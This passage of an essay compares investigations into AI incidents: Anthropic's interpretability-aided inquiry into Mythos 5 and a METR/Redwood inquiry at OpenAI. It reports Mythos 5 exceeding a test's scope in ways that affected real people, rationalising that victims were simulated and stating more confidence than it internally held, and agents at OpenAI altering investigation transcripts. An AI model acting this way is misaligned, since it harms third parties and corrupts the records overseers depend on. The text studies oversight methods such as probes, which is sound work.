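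The autoencoder also produced descriptions of the model "building a justification for continuing" in 103 of 2,430 responses to follow-up questions. Anthropic points out that these may be harmless summaries of the model's written argument that its environment was simulated. A comparison with a second model is open to the same explanation. A stable signal of this kind appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model carried on, and in none of the answers in which it chose to stop. A method that only summarised the text would show the same difference, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for carrying on.

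Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that its internals "weakly" suggested its statements were more confident than its internal state. Only the conclusion about confidence needs evidence from activations, because it compares what the model wrote with what it represented internally, and that evidence is weak so far. The investigators trust the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

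### Inquiries with less access

A separate incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Lindsey cites this assessment as an example of investigations in which Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or on which part of the context drove its decision.

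The institute's own researchers studied the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the original test, read the model's reasoning and asked it questions. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people affected were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

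That shows the model's stated reasons are a poor guide to its conduct, but not whether it had some other representation of the situation while it wrote them. With the behavioural approach, the researchers could also test models from other companies, which work on internals usually can't do, and they found similar results. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

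The investigators of the July incident at OpenAI had less to work with. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Redwood Research says that OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them use its models heavily to analyse the material. With these, they could reconstruct much of what happened, including how many agents took part (about 1,200 sent messages to a shared board).

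The investigators could not test explanations on the model most involved. According to Henry, METR had no way to query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. So they could not interrupt that model with a question or rerun it with one piece of evidence changed, as Anthropic's investigators had done. Henry also searched METR's 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

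METR also found that agents had successfully altered about 7% of the transcripts it checked, all on a small scale, and it could not rule out that it had missed better alterations. The investigators could therefore report what the agents wrote with only some uncertainty, but they had little way to check whether the written reasons were the real ones.

I don't think comparing the two inquiries favours internals. Anthropic used them and got further, but most of what it learned came from running the model again, which METR also asks for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants in future inquiries, none of which requires reading activations. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar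 incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

Inspecting internals after the event would not have solved the problem of altered transcripts either. Companies don't normally store a model's activations because there are far too many of them, so an investigator has to recompute them by running the model on the transcript. If someone has changed the transcript, the activations will match the changed text. Henry suggests running probes for a few chosen concepts while the model is working. Their readings would take up little space, and investigators could later compare them with the transcript if they were kept where the agents couldn't reach them.
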